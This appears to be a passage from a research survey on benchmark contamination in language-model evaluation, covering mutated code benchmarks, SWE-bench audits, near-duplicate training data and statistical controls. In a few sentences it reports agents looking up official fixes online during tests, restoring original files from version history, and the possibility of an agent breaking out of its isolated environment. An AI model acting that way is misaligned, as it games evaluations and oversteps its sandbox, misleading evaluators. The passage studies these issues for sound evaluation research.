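To simulate contamination, Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on CRUXEval. Its accuracy on the original questions roughly tripled. It did worse on the mutated questions than on the originals, but the paper shows the scores only in a chart. In the introduction, they describe the mutated benchmarks as "moderately affected" by the training, but in the results section they describe the effect as "almost negligible" for the combination in the last column of the table above.

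Even a negligible effect would mean only that the contaminated model did about as well on the mutated questions as the clean model did. That combination of mutations lowered the ten other models' CRUXEval scores by 13 to 28 points, so the contaminated model's score would probably be far below the clean model's accuracy on the original questions. Scores on the mutated set may still be useful for comparing models with each other, but they can't replace scores on the originals.

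### DyCodeEval: a new setting for the same algorithm

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, left the program alone and changed the story around it. Their seeds come from HumanEval and from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays four roles:

1. The first agent proposes real-world settings, such as fraud detection in banking, until there are 50.
2. The second takes a random setting and gives each of the function's inputs a meaning in it. A program has already worked out the input types from the seed's tests.
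3. The third rewrites the problem to fit, in one to three sentences.
4. The fourth answers two yes-or-no questions. Does the new text convey the same problem as the old, and does the seed's solution still solve it? If either answer is no, the process starts again.

One seed asks for a function that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the variant, the developer of a recommendation system needs to break users' posts into separate words. The seed's tests still apply, so nobody has to write new ones.

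The validator can make mistakes, and it depends on a strong model. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, 95% of the variants were consistent with their seeds, but this fell to 83% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them. The 95% figure is a little uncertain, because the appendix describes two graduate students checking 60 pairs and gives 95% as the share on which they initially agreed with each other.

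The researchers then fine-tuned small models on the seeds. The table gives the percent chance that at least one of three attempts is correct. For the variants, each attempt is at a different version of the problem.

| Model | Seeds | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, clean | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, contaminated | 82 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, clean | 35 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, contaminated | 88 | 24 |

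The variants remove the inflation but lower scores too far, leaving the contaminated models 9 and 11 points below their clean scores of 22% and 35%. The clean models also lose 5 and 4 points on the variants, so the variants are somewhat harder than the seeds, possibly because HumanEval's problems include sample inputs and outputs, which the rewriting agent is told to leave out. The other 4 and 7 points come from the fine-tuning, which may have damaged the models' ability to solve anything but the exact seeds. The paper reports only averages, so the method's fidelity is unknown.

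Scores varied little across ten complete sets of variants, so evaluators could draw a new set for every test. However, the variants could still be easier or harder than the seeds.

With 50 settings and 50 sets of meanings for each, a seed problem has 2,500 possible variants, but the same program solves them all. A model that can match a variant to the original problem can therefore reproduce the solution it memorised. The deliberately contaminated models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at this matching.

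Chen, Pusarla and Ray also compared seed and variant scores for other public models. Most models lay close to a straight line, but on both benchmarks Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did better on the seeds than its variant scores predicted, which the researchers suspect is due to contamination. This method can identify an unusually contaminated model, but if most models had seen the seeds, the line itself would be shifted.

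### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

HumanEval and CRUXEval use programs of a few lines. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model must fix a problem in a real software project from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a written report of the problem and the project's repository (its full collection of files), then works as an agent, reading files and running commands. Hidden tests check the repair. Some of them fail before the fix and should pass afterwards, and others should pass throughout. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

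OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions.
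- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One official repair fixed three problems, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were close to impossible to pass fairly. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models could hardly have raised it further by solving tasks fairly.

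A model that remembers the official repair also knows the names that the hidden tests require, so memory could help it pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue report did not mention, and the model correctly stated in its written reasoning that the parameter appeared in a later release of the software.

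OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes. Gemini could give the corrected line of code from a task's identification number alone.

Tests can also be too lenient. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, one agent based on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74.2% to 56.8% and from 15th place to 22nd. An agent based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 75.0% to 64.2% but rose from 8th place to 2nd. Some of these losses may be unfair, since stronger tests can also be too narrow. Programming has an advantage over other subjects because tests can check answers automatically, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears because the tests are not always right.

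### Mutating a whole repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to keep SWE-bench Verified in use by disguising its repositories. They made four kinds of change:

- A language model rewrites the problem report.
- A translator between the agent and the repository replaces the project's own names. The agent might see `LedgerSuite` where the real code has `QuerySet`, and the translator converts its commands back before they run.
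- A program reorders the functions within each file.
- A language model rewrites the code near the fault so that it looks different but still has the fault.

All four changes together lowered the success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The new names lowered them more than any other single change. The agents also took more steps, and spent over 80% of the extra steps exploring the repository.

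The researchers also applied the same changes to tasks created after the models' release, a control that most mutation studies lack. Cheng and colleagues proposed this before-and-after design for VeRA. Success rates held up on the new tasks, although the agents still had to do more work, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the fall on the older tasks. However, the new tasks came from a single month, so the set was probably much smaller than Verified and could have been too small to show a modest fall.

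It is less clear what the models were familiar with, though many had evidently seen the tasks themselves. When human experts revealed the problem reports a piece at a time, each model recalled undisclosed details in more than 65% of tasks, and repair code or test content in more than 18%. But the best-known projects in SWE-bench, such as the web framework Django, are also tools that programmers use every day, and knowing the names in Django's code is part of the skill of repairing it. Changing the names removes that legitimate advantage as well as the benefit of memorised repairs, so the fall in scores does not measure contamination alone.

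In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more localized changes and found smaller effects. They took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, and applied random selections from a list of 14 edits, such as renaming local variables, swapping the branches of a condition and adding code that never runs. They tested four models, each with two sets of agent software, on both benchmarks, giving 16 combinations. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was significant in 6 of the 16.

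Agents' results vary from run to run, so the researchers ran the agents repeatedly on both the original and the changed repositories. They were studying robustness and did not separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks. Some edits also add decoys, such as an unused function named after a term in the problem report, which could mislead an agent that had never seen the project.

### Rewriting only the request

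In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) left the repositories unchanged and rewrote the requests for 381 tasks from the same two benchmarks. They made the requests shorter and more casual than GitHub reports, to resemble what programmers really type. The success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second.

The researchers then separated the effect of the wording from that of the missing information. When they reworded requests but kept all the information, success rates on bug repairs did not change on average, and none of the four models in this part of the study showed a significant difference. Removing the description of how the software should behave lowered success rates by 8.0 points. The overall fall therefore reflects harder, less complete requests and is not a sign of contamination. *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier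 study by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang with a similar aim, changed several features of the requests at once. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to tell which changes mattered.

The models may still have had a memorised advantage even though rewording had no effect, because the names and files in the repository were unchanged. In the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues, changing the names had the largest effect.

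### Why equivalence is hard to guarantee

In a function of five lines, anyone can see whether an edit is safe. In a repository, that may depend on code in a distant file. Mahmud and colleagues describe three sources of trouble:

- **Names:** an edit may introduce a call to `next`, a standard Python function, in a file where the project has defined its own `next`.
- **Types:** swapping a + b for b + a is harmless if both are numbers. If they are pieces of text, "ab" becomes "ba", and Python code often does not state which they are.
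- **Self-inspection:** some programs examine their own structure while running, so even an unused function can change what they do.

These cases are rare, but one changed repository may contain thousands of edits. The researchers checked each type of edit on three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept a changed repository only if the tests for existing features still passed and the tests for the fault still failed. These checks are sensible, but they can only find differences that a test covers, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified show that its tests have gaps.

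An edited repository can also behave identically to the original and still be a different task for the agent, because strange code can make the agent suspicious. In trials by Mahmud and colleagues, agents frequently noticed the planted code and restored the original files from the project's history, until the researchers limited how many files the edits could touch.

### New benchmarks, new faults

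OpenAI first responded to the problems with SWE-bench Verified by recommending a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, and most of them require longer repairs. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers had found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

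The faults were much the same as before, including tests that were too strict or too lenient and instructions that left out requirements. OpenAI attributes them to the tasks' origin in real projects, where programmers write problem reports and tests for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions. The tests check one particular repair and were not meant to accept every correct one. A new benchmark assembled in the same way from other GitHub projects is likely to have the same weakness, even if it is uncontaminated.

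In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark by hand. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed the tasks that automatic audits had flagged. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. In one task, the hidden test required an app's name to be "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". The corrected instructions tell agents to leave out ".app". The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

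The strongest agents now solve nearly all of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%. Part of the rise from earlier scores comes from repairs to the benchmark, because some tasks that every system used to fail are now easy. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. The team also cut off internet access during tests because agents had been looking up the official fixes. Models may still have seen those fixes in training, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues list memorisation among the limitations of their benchmark.

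## When models have trained on near copies of the questions

A variant whose exact text is new can still be familiar to a model that has trained on other variants of the same seed, on paraphrases that a filter missed, or on problems from the same generator. Tests of update methods have mostly left out this possibility. Sun and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on the original questions, so their resistance scores cover only that case. But Apple's GSM-Symbolic variants are public, so anyone can train a model on them.

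### Training on reworded test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, gave an early demonstration of the problem. They had a language model reword each test question until an overlap filter no longer matched it to the original. They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

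| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. The training included 16 passes over MMLU, so an accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect.

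Training on translated test questions also raised scores. Llama 2 7B scored 74.3% on the English MMLU test after training on Chinese versions of the questions and options. It scored 91.1% when only the questions in the training data were translated, probably because it had trained on the same English options that appear in the test.

These experiments show that training on a near copy of a question can inflate a model's score on the original, but they do not show whether it also helps with other questions of the same type, which matters more when a test uses fresh variants.

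### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied how common near copies are and how far their effects spread. They searched all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

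They were looking for semantic duplicates, training items with the same content as a test question but different wording. An item counted if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. The search had three steps:

1. An embedding model turned every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists.
2. For each test question, a program picked up to 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets.
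3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it flagged.

They used this judging step for the two programming benchmarks and inspected the closest matches for the other two themselves.

| Benchmark | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python problems | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Competition programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
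| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5%, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No duplicates |

The exact copies of ZebraLogic were in the reinforcement learning data, and Olmo's developers have since corrected the mistake. Ordinary filters would have missed nearly all the semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' published filters, which together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

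The definition of a duplicate is so broad that an introductory programming textbook would contain many duplicates of MBPP problems. One MBPP problem is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its "duplicate" is a line of C code that does so. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same.

The CodeForces figure also depends on the judge raising very few false alarms. The study confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs, about 2.5 per problem, from as many as 500 candidates per problem. A false-alarm rate of half a percent could alone produce that many, and the human-checked sample was too small to rule out such a low rate. But the judge also missed some real duplicates, and the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds. The MBPP result is safer, because for about 90% of the problems the closest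 match was already a duplicate.

### Gains on questions the model had not seen

The team then split three of the benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 7B on exact or near copies of one half. They tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training. For comparison, they also trained the model on texts from its own training data that were only similar to the test questions. All scores are accuracy in percent.

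| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same mysteries retold | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Merely similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Merely similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
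| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Merely similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries raised scores on the other half just as much as on the trained half. Scores on the related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that TrueDetective is a weak control, since Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it and the puzzles may be too hard for a modest improvement to show.

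The pattern did not appear on the other two benchmarks. Training on paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles did not help the model solve held-out puzzles, although it had already seen many of those in earlier training. On MBPP, the 7-point rise on held-out problems is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Accuracy on the related HumanEval benchmark also rose, by 12 points, so the model seems more likely to have improved at programming in general.

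MuSR may be unusually easy to learn in this way. Its mysteries come from a generator that builds a logic tree for each one and has a language model turn the tree into a story with two suspects. To make near copies, Spiesberger and colleagues ran this generator again on the same trees. A model that learns how the generator distinguishes the murderer from the innocent suspect can apply this to any story the generator produces. Some of the gain may also come from the worked solutions. In a shorter training run on exact copies, accuracy reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

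### Why fresh variants can be inflated too

From the model's point of view, an unseen mystery is much like a fresh variant, a new text of a familiar kind. A variant may be even more familiar, because it shares a seed with something in the training data. If the seeds and variants are equally hard, the scores break down like this:

score on seeds = clean score + gain from practising the type + gain from having met the seeds

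score on variants = clean score + gain from practising the type

The difference between the two scores is only the last term, the familiarity drop, because the gain from practising the question type is in both and cancels out. After training on the retold mysteries, Olmo 3 scored 85.8% on the seen half of MuSR and 86.2% on the unseen half. Both scores are about 20 points higher than before training, but comparing them with each other shows no sign of inflation. Comparisons between old and new questions, including GSM1k and VeRA, miss inflation that raises both scores equally.

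### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning on only near copies is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a mixture. About 40% of the 0.1% of training examples most similar to a given MBPP problem were duplicates, so they estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with retold mysteries, four for each of 125 seen questions. The table gives accuracy on the unseen questions after ten passes over the data.

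| Base model | Ordinary data only (%) | With retold mysteries (%) | With exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on the retold mysteries raised accuracy by a statistically significant 10 to 11 points in all three models. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of its final gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse.

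The experiment's share of near copies may be unrealistically high. MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the mixture, while the search had found none in Olmo's data. The estimated rate also looks high. If it held for all 257 problems in the MBPP test set, their duplicates would make up a tenth of the training data, unless many examples duplicate several problems at once. The experiment shows that a small share of near copies can be enough to inflate scores, but not how much real scores are inflated.

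### Practising on a generator

Other researchers have trained models on a problem generator deliberately, to teach them to reason. Their results show how far the benefits reach.

Training on questions from a generator can greatly raise a model's score on new questions from the same generator. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model's score on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, rose from 1% to 77% after it trained on that puzzle. Its average score on other puzzles also rose, from 9% to 21%.

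In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much training helps as the test problems become less like the training problems. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on easy problems from a set of templates. On logic grid puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points on new puzzles of the same difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training mostly did not improve accuracy on problems that combined two separately practised skills, and accuracy on problems that needed a new method usually stayed near zero.

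This suggests that training on a template inflates scores on questions with resampled numbers much more than scores on questions that need a different method, such as MATH-Perturb's hard edits. The hard edits limit this inflation only until developers train on them too.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found broader benefits. Their library has over 100 problem generators, and they argue that it eliminates memorisation concerns because no two generated problems are identical. A model could still memorise a method, but they also tested a small Qwen model on kinds of problem it had not practised. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53%, and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on the library's mathematics generators raised its score on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%, though a similar Llama model gained only 1.1 points. Neither model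 improved noticeably on GSM8K. Some of the gain on MATH may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, but the transfer between subjects is hard to explain by familiarity with a template alone.

### Whether practice is contamination or learning

The best argument for treating practice as learning is that it produces a useful skill. A model that has practised arithmetic word problems is better at solving them, which helps anyone who needs them solved. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, accept practice on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They point out that much work on language models aims to bring training closer to the tasks that models will face.

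The opposing argument is that readers use a high MuSR score mainly as evidence that a model can reason through a long text. If practice adds 20 points on MuSR and nothing elsewhere, that inference fails. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, call the narrower skill "exam-oriented competence" and contrast it with understanding that transfers to unseen tasks. *Measuring what Matters* also warns that memory of closely related information can undermine a test's validity, and recommends checking common training data for similar material as well as for the questions themselves.

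Even if practice is legitimate, it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When they gave every model the same large amount of practice, the advantage disappeared. They therefore recommend giving all models equal practice before testing them.

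That remedy needs suitable training data, and results vary with the data chosen. The method in Wang and Heckel (2026), *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, needs only one question with a known answer. The model is first trained on that question, then on the test questions without their reference answers. In the second stage, it is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. In published results, models fine-tuned for mathematics from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten that base model by an average of 27 points. When the base model and the fine-tuned models were all trained this way, the gap nearly vanished, although models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

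Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with similar questions rather than better reasoning. However, the base model may have learned the same skill during the extra practice. Giving models equal practice is a good way to compare what they could do after some training, but people who use a released model get it without that practice.

Whether practice invalidates a score depends on what people take the score to mean:

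| Intended meaning of the score | Effect of practice on the same type of question | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at this type of question | Builds the skill | The test questions and close copies of them |
| A broader ability, such as reasoning | Can raise the score much more than the ability | Whole types of question |
| Ability to handle unfamiliar problems | Makes the test invalid | Anything that teaches the method |
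| Ability to learn from practice | Is part of the test | Everything except the practice tasks provided |

Training on code for the volume of a sphere is ordinary study if MBPP is meant to test basic Python, but it is a problem if MBPP is meant to show that a model can invent algorithms. For claims about a broader ability, holding back whole VeRA programs, as Cheng and colleagues advise, is better protection than holding back new draws. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

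*GDPevo* (2026) is an example of the last row. It gives an agent five practice tasks and then five test tasks in the same business setting, to see whether the agent learns from experience. Practice that is too similar to the test spoils the result, because improvement "may reflect template reuse". If the practice is unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement is uninformative because the agent had nothing useful to learn from it. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which rules carry over and what changes.

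### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by what the model has met and which remedy would help:

| Type | What the model has met | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, including in paraphrase or translation | Keep the test private; remove it from training data |
| Derivative | The document on which someone based the question | Control the sources; require evidence from several of them |
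| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks it to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that questions of this kind follow | Alter the questions or generate new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolate the test, remove stray answers and review the transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. For example, a private medical test is compromised from the start if its makers based the questions on published case reports that were in the model's training data.

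Angulo and colleagues argue that publishing a way to regenerate the questions reduces direct, temporal and distributional contamination. This is too optimistic for many of the methods used to rework benchmarks. New wording or numbers can help against direct contamination, but the model may still know the answer to a reworded question about a past event. A public generator can even cause distributional contamination, since developers can train on its output.

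Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to check for distributional contamination by choosing a set of changes to the benchmark in advance and reporting scores before and after making them. A clear drop is evidence of a problem, but not proof. The lack of a drop doesn't rule out a problem, because practice can raise both scores equally, as the MuSR results show.

Reworking the questions cannot stop a model from finding answers during the test. An agent with internet access may find the benchmark and its answers online, and one working in a software repository may find the official fix in the version history. Changing a question's numbers makes its published answer wrong, but the agent can still copy the published method, and rewording does not remove an answer key left in the agent's files. Cutting off internet access and removing answers from the files help, although in rare cases a capable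 agent may break out of its isolated environment.

Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out for everyone who uses their test. Angulo and colleagues therefore designed a form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

- the results for each subgroup of questions;
- the software, number of attempts and other resources the model had;
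- the precautions against each of the five types;
- whether others can regenerate the questions.

"Unknown" is a valid entry, because outsiders often have no way to check a closed model's training data.

### An audit of what developers and evaluators disclose

To see how much of this information people already publish, Angulo and colleagues collected 41 documents, including system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Two coders who had not helped design the study looked for eight items in each document: the five types of contamination and the form's other three fields. For each item, they recorded whether the document gave full details, a partial mention or nothing, or whether the item did not apply.

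The coders often disagreed. The study measures their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The version of kappa used here gives partial credit for near misses. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated some of the work, the two attempts had a kappa of 0.84.

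Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every code was "nothing" and chance alone would produce that much agreement. They did disagree about acquired contamination, where their codes matched on only 55% of documents and many of the disputes were about whether the item applied. The researchers have since written explicit rules for deciding when it applies but have not tested them.

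After a member of the team settled the disputed codes, 38 documents remained in the analysis. Of these, 39% gave full results for subgroups, 13% fully described the testing conditions, and 11% fully covered regeneration. Only 5% gave full details on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The individual percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed. For acquired contamination, the 5% figure is one of the 21 documents to which the item applied.

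## What the cases share and where they differ

The methods in the table are all meant to produce scores that depend less on memorization. They differ in what they keep from the old benchmark and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

| Method | What stays fixed | Source of reference answers | New questions on demand? | Cost | Access to the model | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
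| Rewording (Clean-Eval, inference-time decontamination, Meta Probing Agents) | Meaning and answer | Seed | Yes, with the same answer | Calls to a language model | Text output; also token probabilities for inference-time decontamination | Ten models before and after contamination |
| Mimicking and extending | Style or topic | The model that writes the question | Yes | Calls to a language model, plus answer checks | Text output | Models before and after contamination |
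| TED, LNE-Blocking, patching, RailCap | The questions | Seed | No | TED: 51 answers per question; patching: about 78 hours on three GPUs | From text output (TED) to full weights (patching) | Small models contaminated on purpose |
| GSM1k, Retro-Misconceptions | Style and intended difficulty | Human writers | No | GSM1k: about $149 a problem | Text output | People and older models compare the two sets |
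| GSM-Symbolic | Wording and calculation | Handwritten template | Yes | 100 handwritten templates | Text output | No clean control; a rerun in 2026 |
| MATH-Perturb | Most of the wording | Human annotators | No | Two hand edits to each of 279 problems | Text output | Falls on MATH's training and test portions |
| VeRA, equivalent variants | Calculation | Program written by GPT-5 | Yes | About $100 for GSM8K, $11 per AIME problem | Text output | Human audit; a less familiar benchmark as control |
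| Mutated programs | What the program does | Running the program or its tests | Yes | Little computing | Text output | One small model trained on the seeds |
| DyCodeEval | Algorithm | The seed's tests | Yes | Calls to a language model | Text output | Small models before and after contamination |
| Disguised repositories | The fault and the software's behaviour | Existing tests | Yes | Rewriting and test runs | Control of the agent's commands | Tasks newer than the models |

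An evaluator who wants an endless supply of questions needs a way to get correct answers with little effort. Templates and programs provide one, but only for questions whose answers a program can compute or check. Hand-written questions can cover more subjects, but their supply is fixed.

The studies also leave a gap in validation. Researchers who compared clean and contaminated copies of a model used open models with at most 34 billion parameters. Those who tested frontier models had no clean copies, so they had to compare different sets of questions.

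### Three reasons for a fall in accuracy

Besides lost familiarity and harder variants, a fall from seeds to variants can come from wrong reference answers. With chance included:

fall = familiarity drop + added difficulty + added label errors + chance

Reworking a benchmark can make it much harder. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) turns the options of a multiple-choice question into numbered statements and writes new options about them, such as "statement II is true and the others are false" or "statement I is false". More than one new option can be right. On MMLU, this lowered accuracy from 89.84% to 42.86%. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to difficulty in combining logical conditions, and argue that memorising the old answer does not help with the new question. Even if that is right, the 47-point fall does not measure how much memorisation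 contributed to the original score, because the task has changed so much.

The effect of label errors is easier to calculate. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 95%, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the answer key and never happen to match them, its score will be

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

or about 90%. If the seeds had a perfect answer key and the variants have this one, accuracy falls by about 5 points without any contamination or added difficulty.

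If the errors are in the seeds instead, a clean model gains about 5 points on correctly labelled variants. That gain could hide an equal familiarity drop, as may have happened with VeRA's GSM8K variants. A contaminated model may also have memorised the wrong answers, so it could score 100% on the seeds, while a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%.

Errors of this size are realistic. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect solver would score 84% on those questions. The reviewers selected text-only problems that need several steps, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark.

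Language models also write faulty questions. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. The share that failed the quality checks ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Models that wrote more unusable questions also tended to write questions that separated strong from weak models less well (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suspect that many question sets look hard only because they contain invalid or ambiguous questions. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six question writers and could easily be chance.

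### What a valid control must satisfy

To isolate the familiarity drop, an evaluator can apply the same update to a control benchmark and subtract its fall, as Cheng and colleagues did for VeRA. Write F for the familiarity drop, D for added difficulty and L for added label errors. Apart from chance, the subtraction gives

fall on old benchmark − fall on control = (F_old − F_control) + (D_old − D_control) + (L_old − L_control)

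This difference equals F_old only if the models have not seen the control's seeds and the update adds the same difficulty and label errors to both benchmarks. The test portion of MATH, which can serve as a control in MATH-Perturb, does not meet the first condition because it is also public. Subtracting its fall gives only the difference in familiarity between the two portions.

The requirement of equal difficulty is less simple than it sounds. Here is an invented case in which the model has never seen either benchmark:

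| | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on variants | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 75% | 60% | 15.0 |
| Control benchmark | 96% | 92.3% | 3.7 |

The update halved the odds of a correct answer on both benchmarks, from 3:1 to 1.5:1 on the old one (75% to 60% accuracy) and from 24:1 to 12:1 on the control (96% to 92.3%). The true familiarity drop is therefore zero. Subtracting the control's drop from the old benchmark's gives 11.3 points instead, because halving the odds lowers accuracy by fewer points when a model starts near 100%.

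A control benchmark should therefore start at a similar accuracy, or the evaluator should compare changes in odds, as in the mixed-effects analysis of GSM-Symbolic. Comparing odds would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if new numbers made only the old benchmark's problems longer.

A control model has to meet similar requirements. It must not have trained on the seeds or near copies of them, and harder questions must affect it as much as they affect the tested model. Old models often meet only the first requirement, because they already fail most of the questions and harder ones can't lower their scores much. The best control is a copy of the tested model that was trained without the seeds or near copies of them.

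### Fresh questions or a shared test

If every evaluator draws new questions, every model takes a different test, and equal scores can represent different levels of ability, as Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. Evaluators can compare scores directly if they all use the same draw, but that draw is then a static benchmark and can leak like any other.

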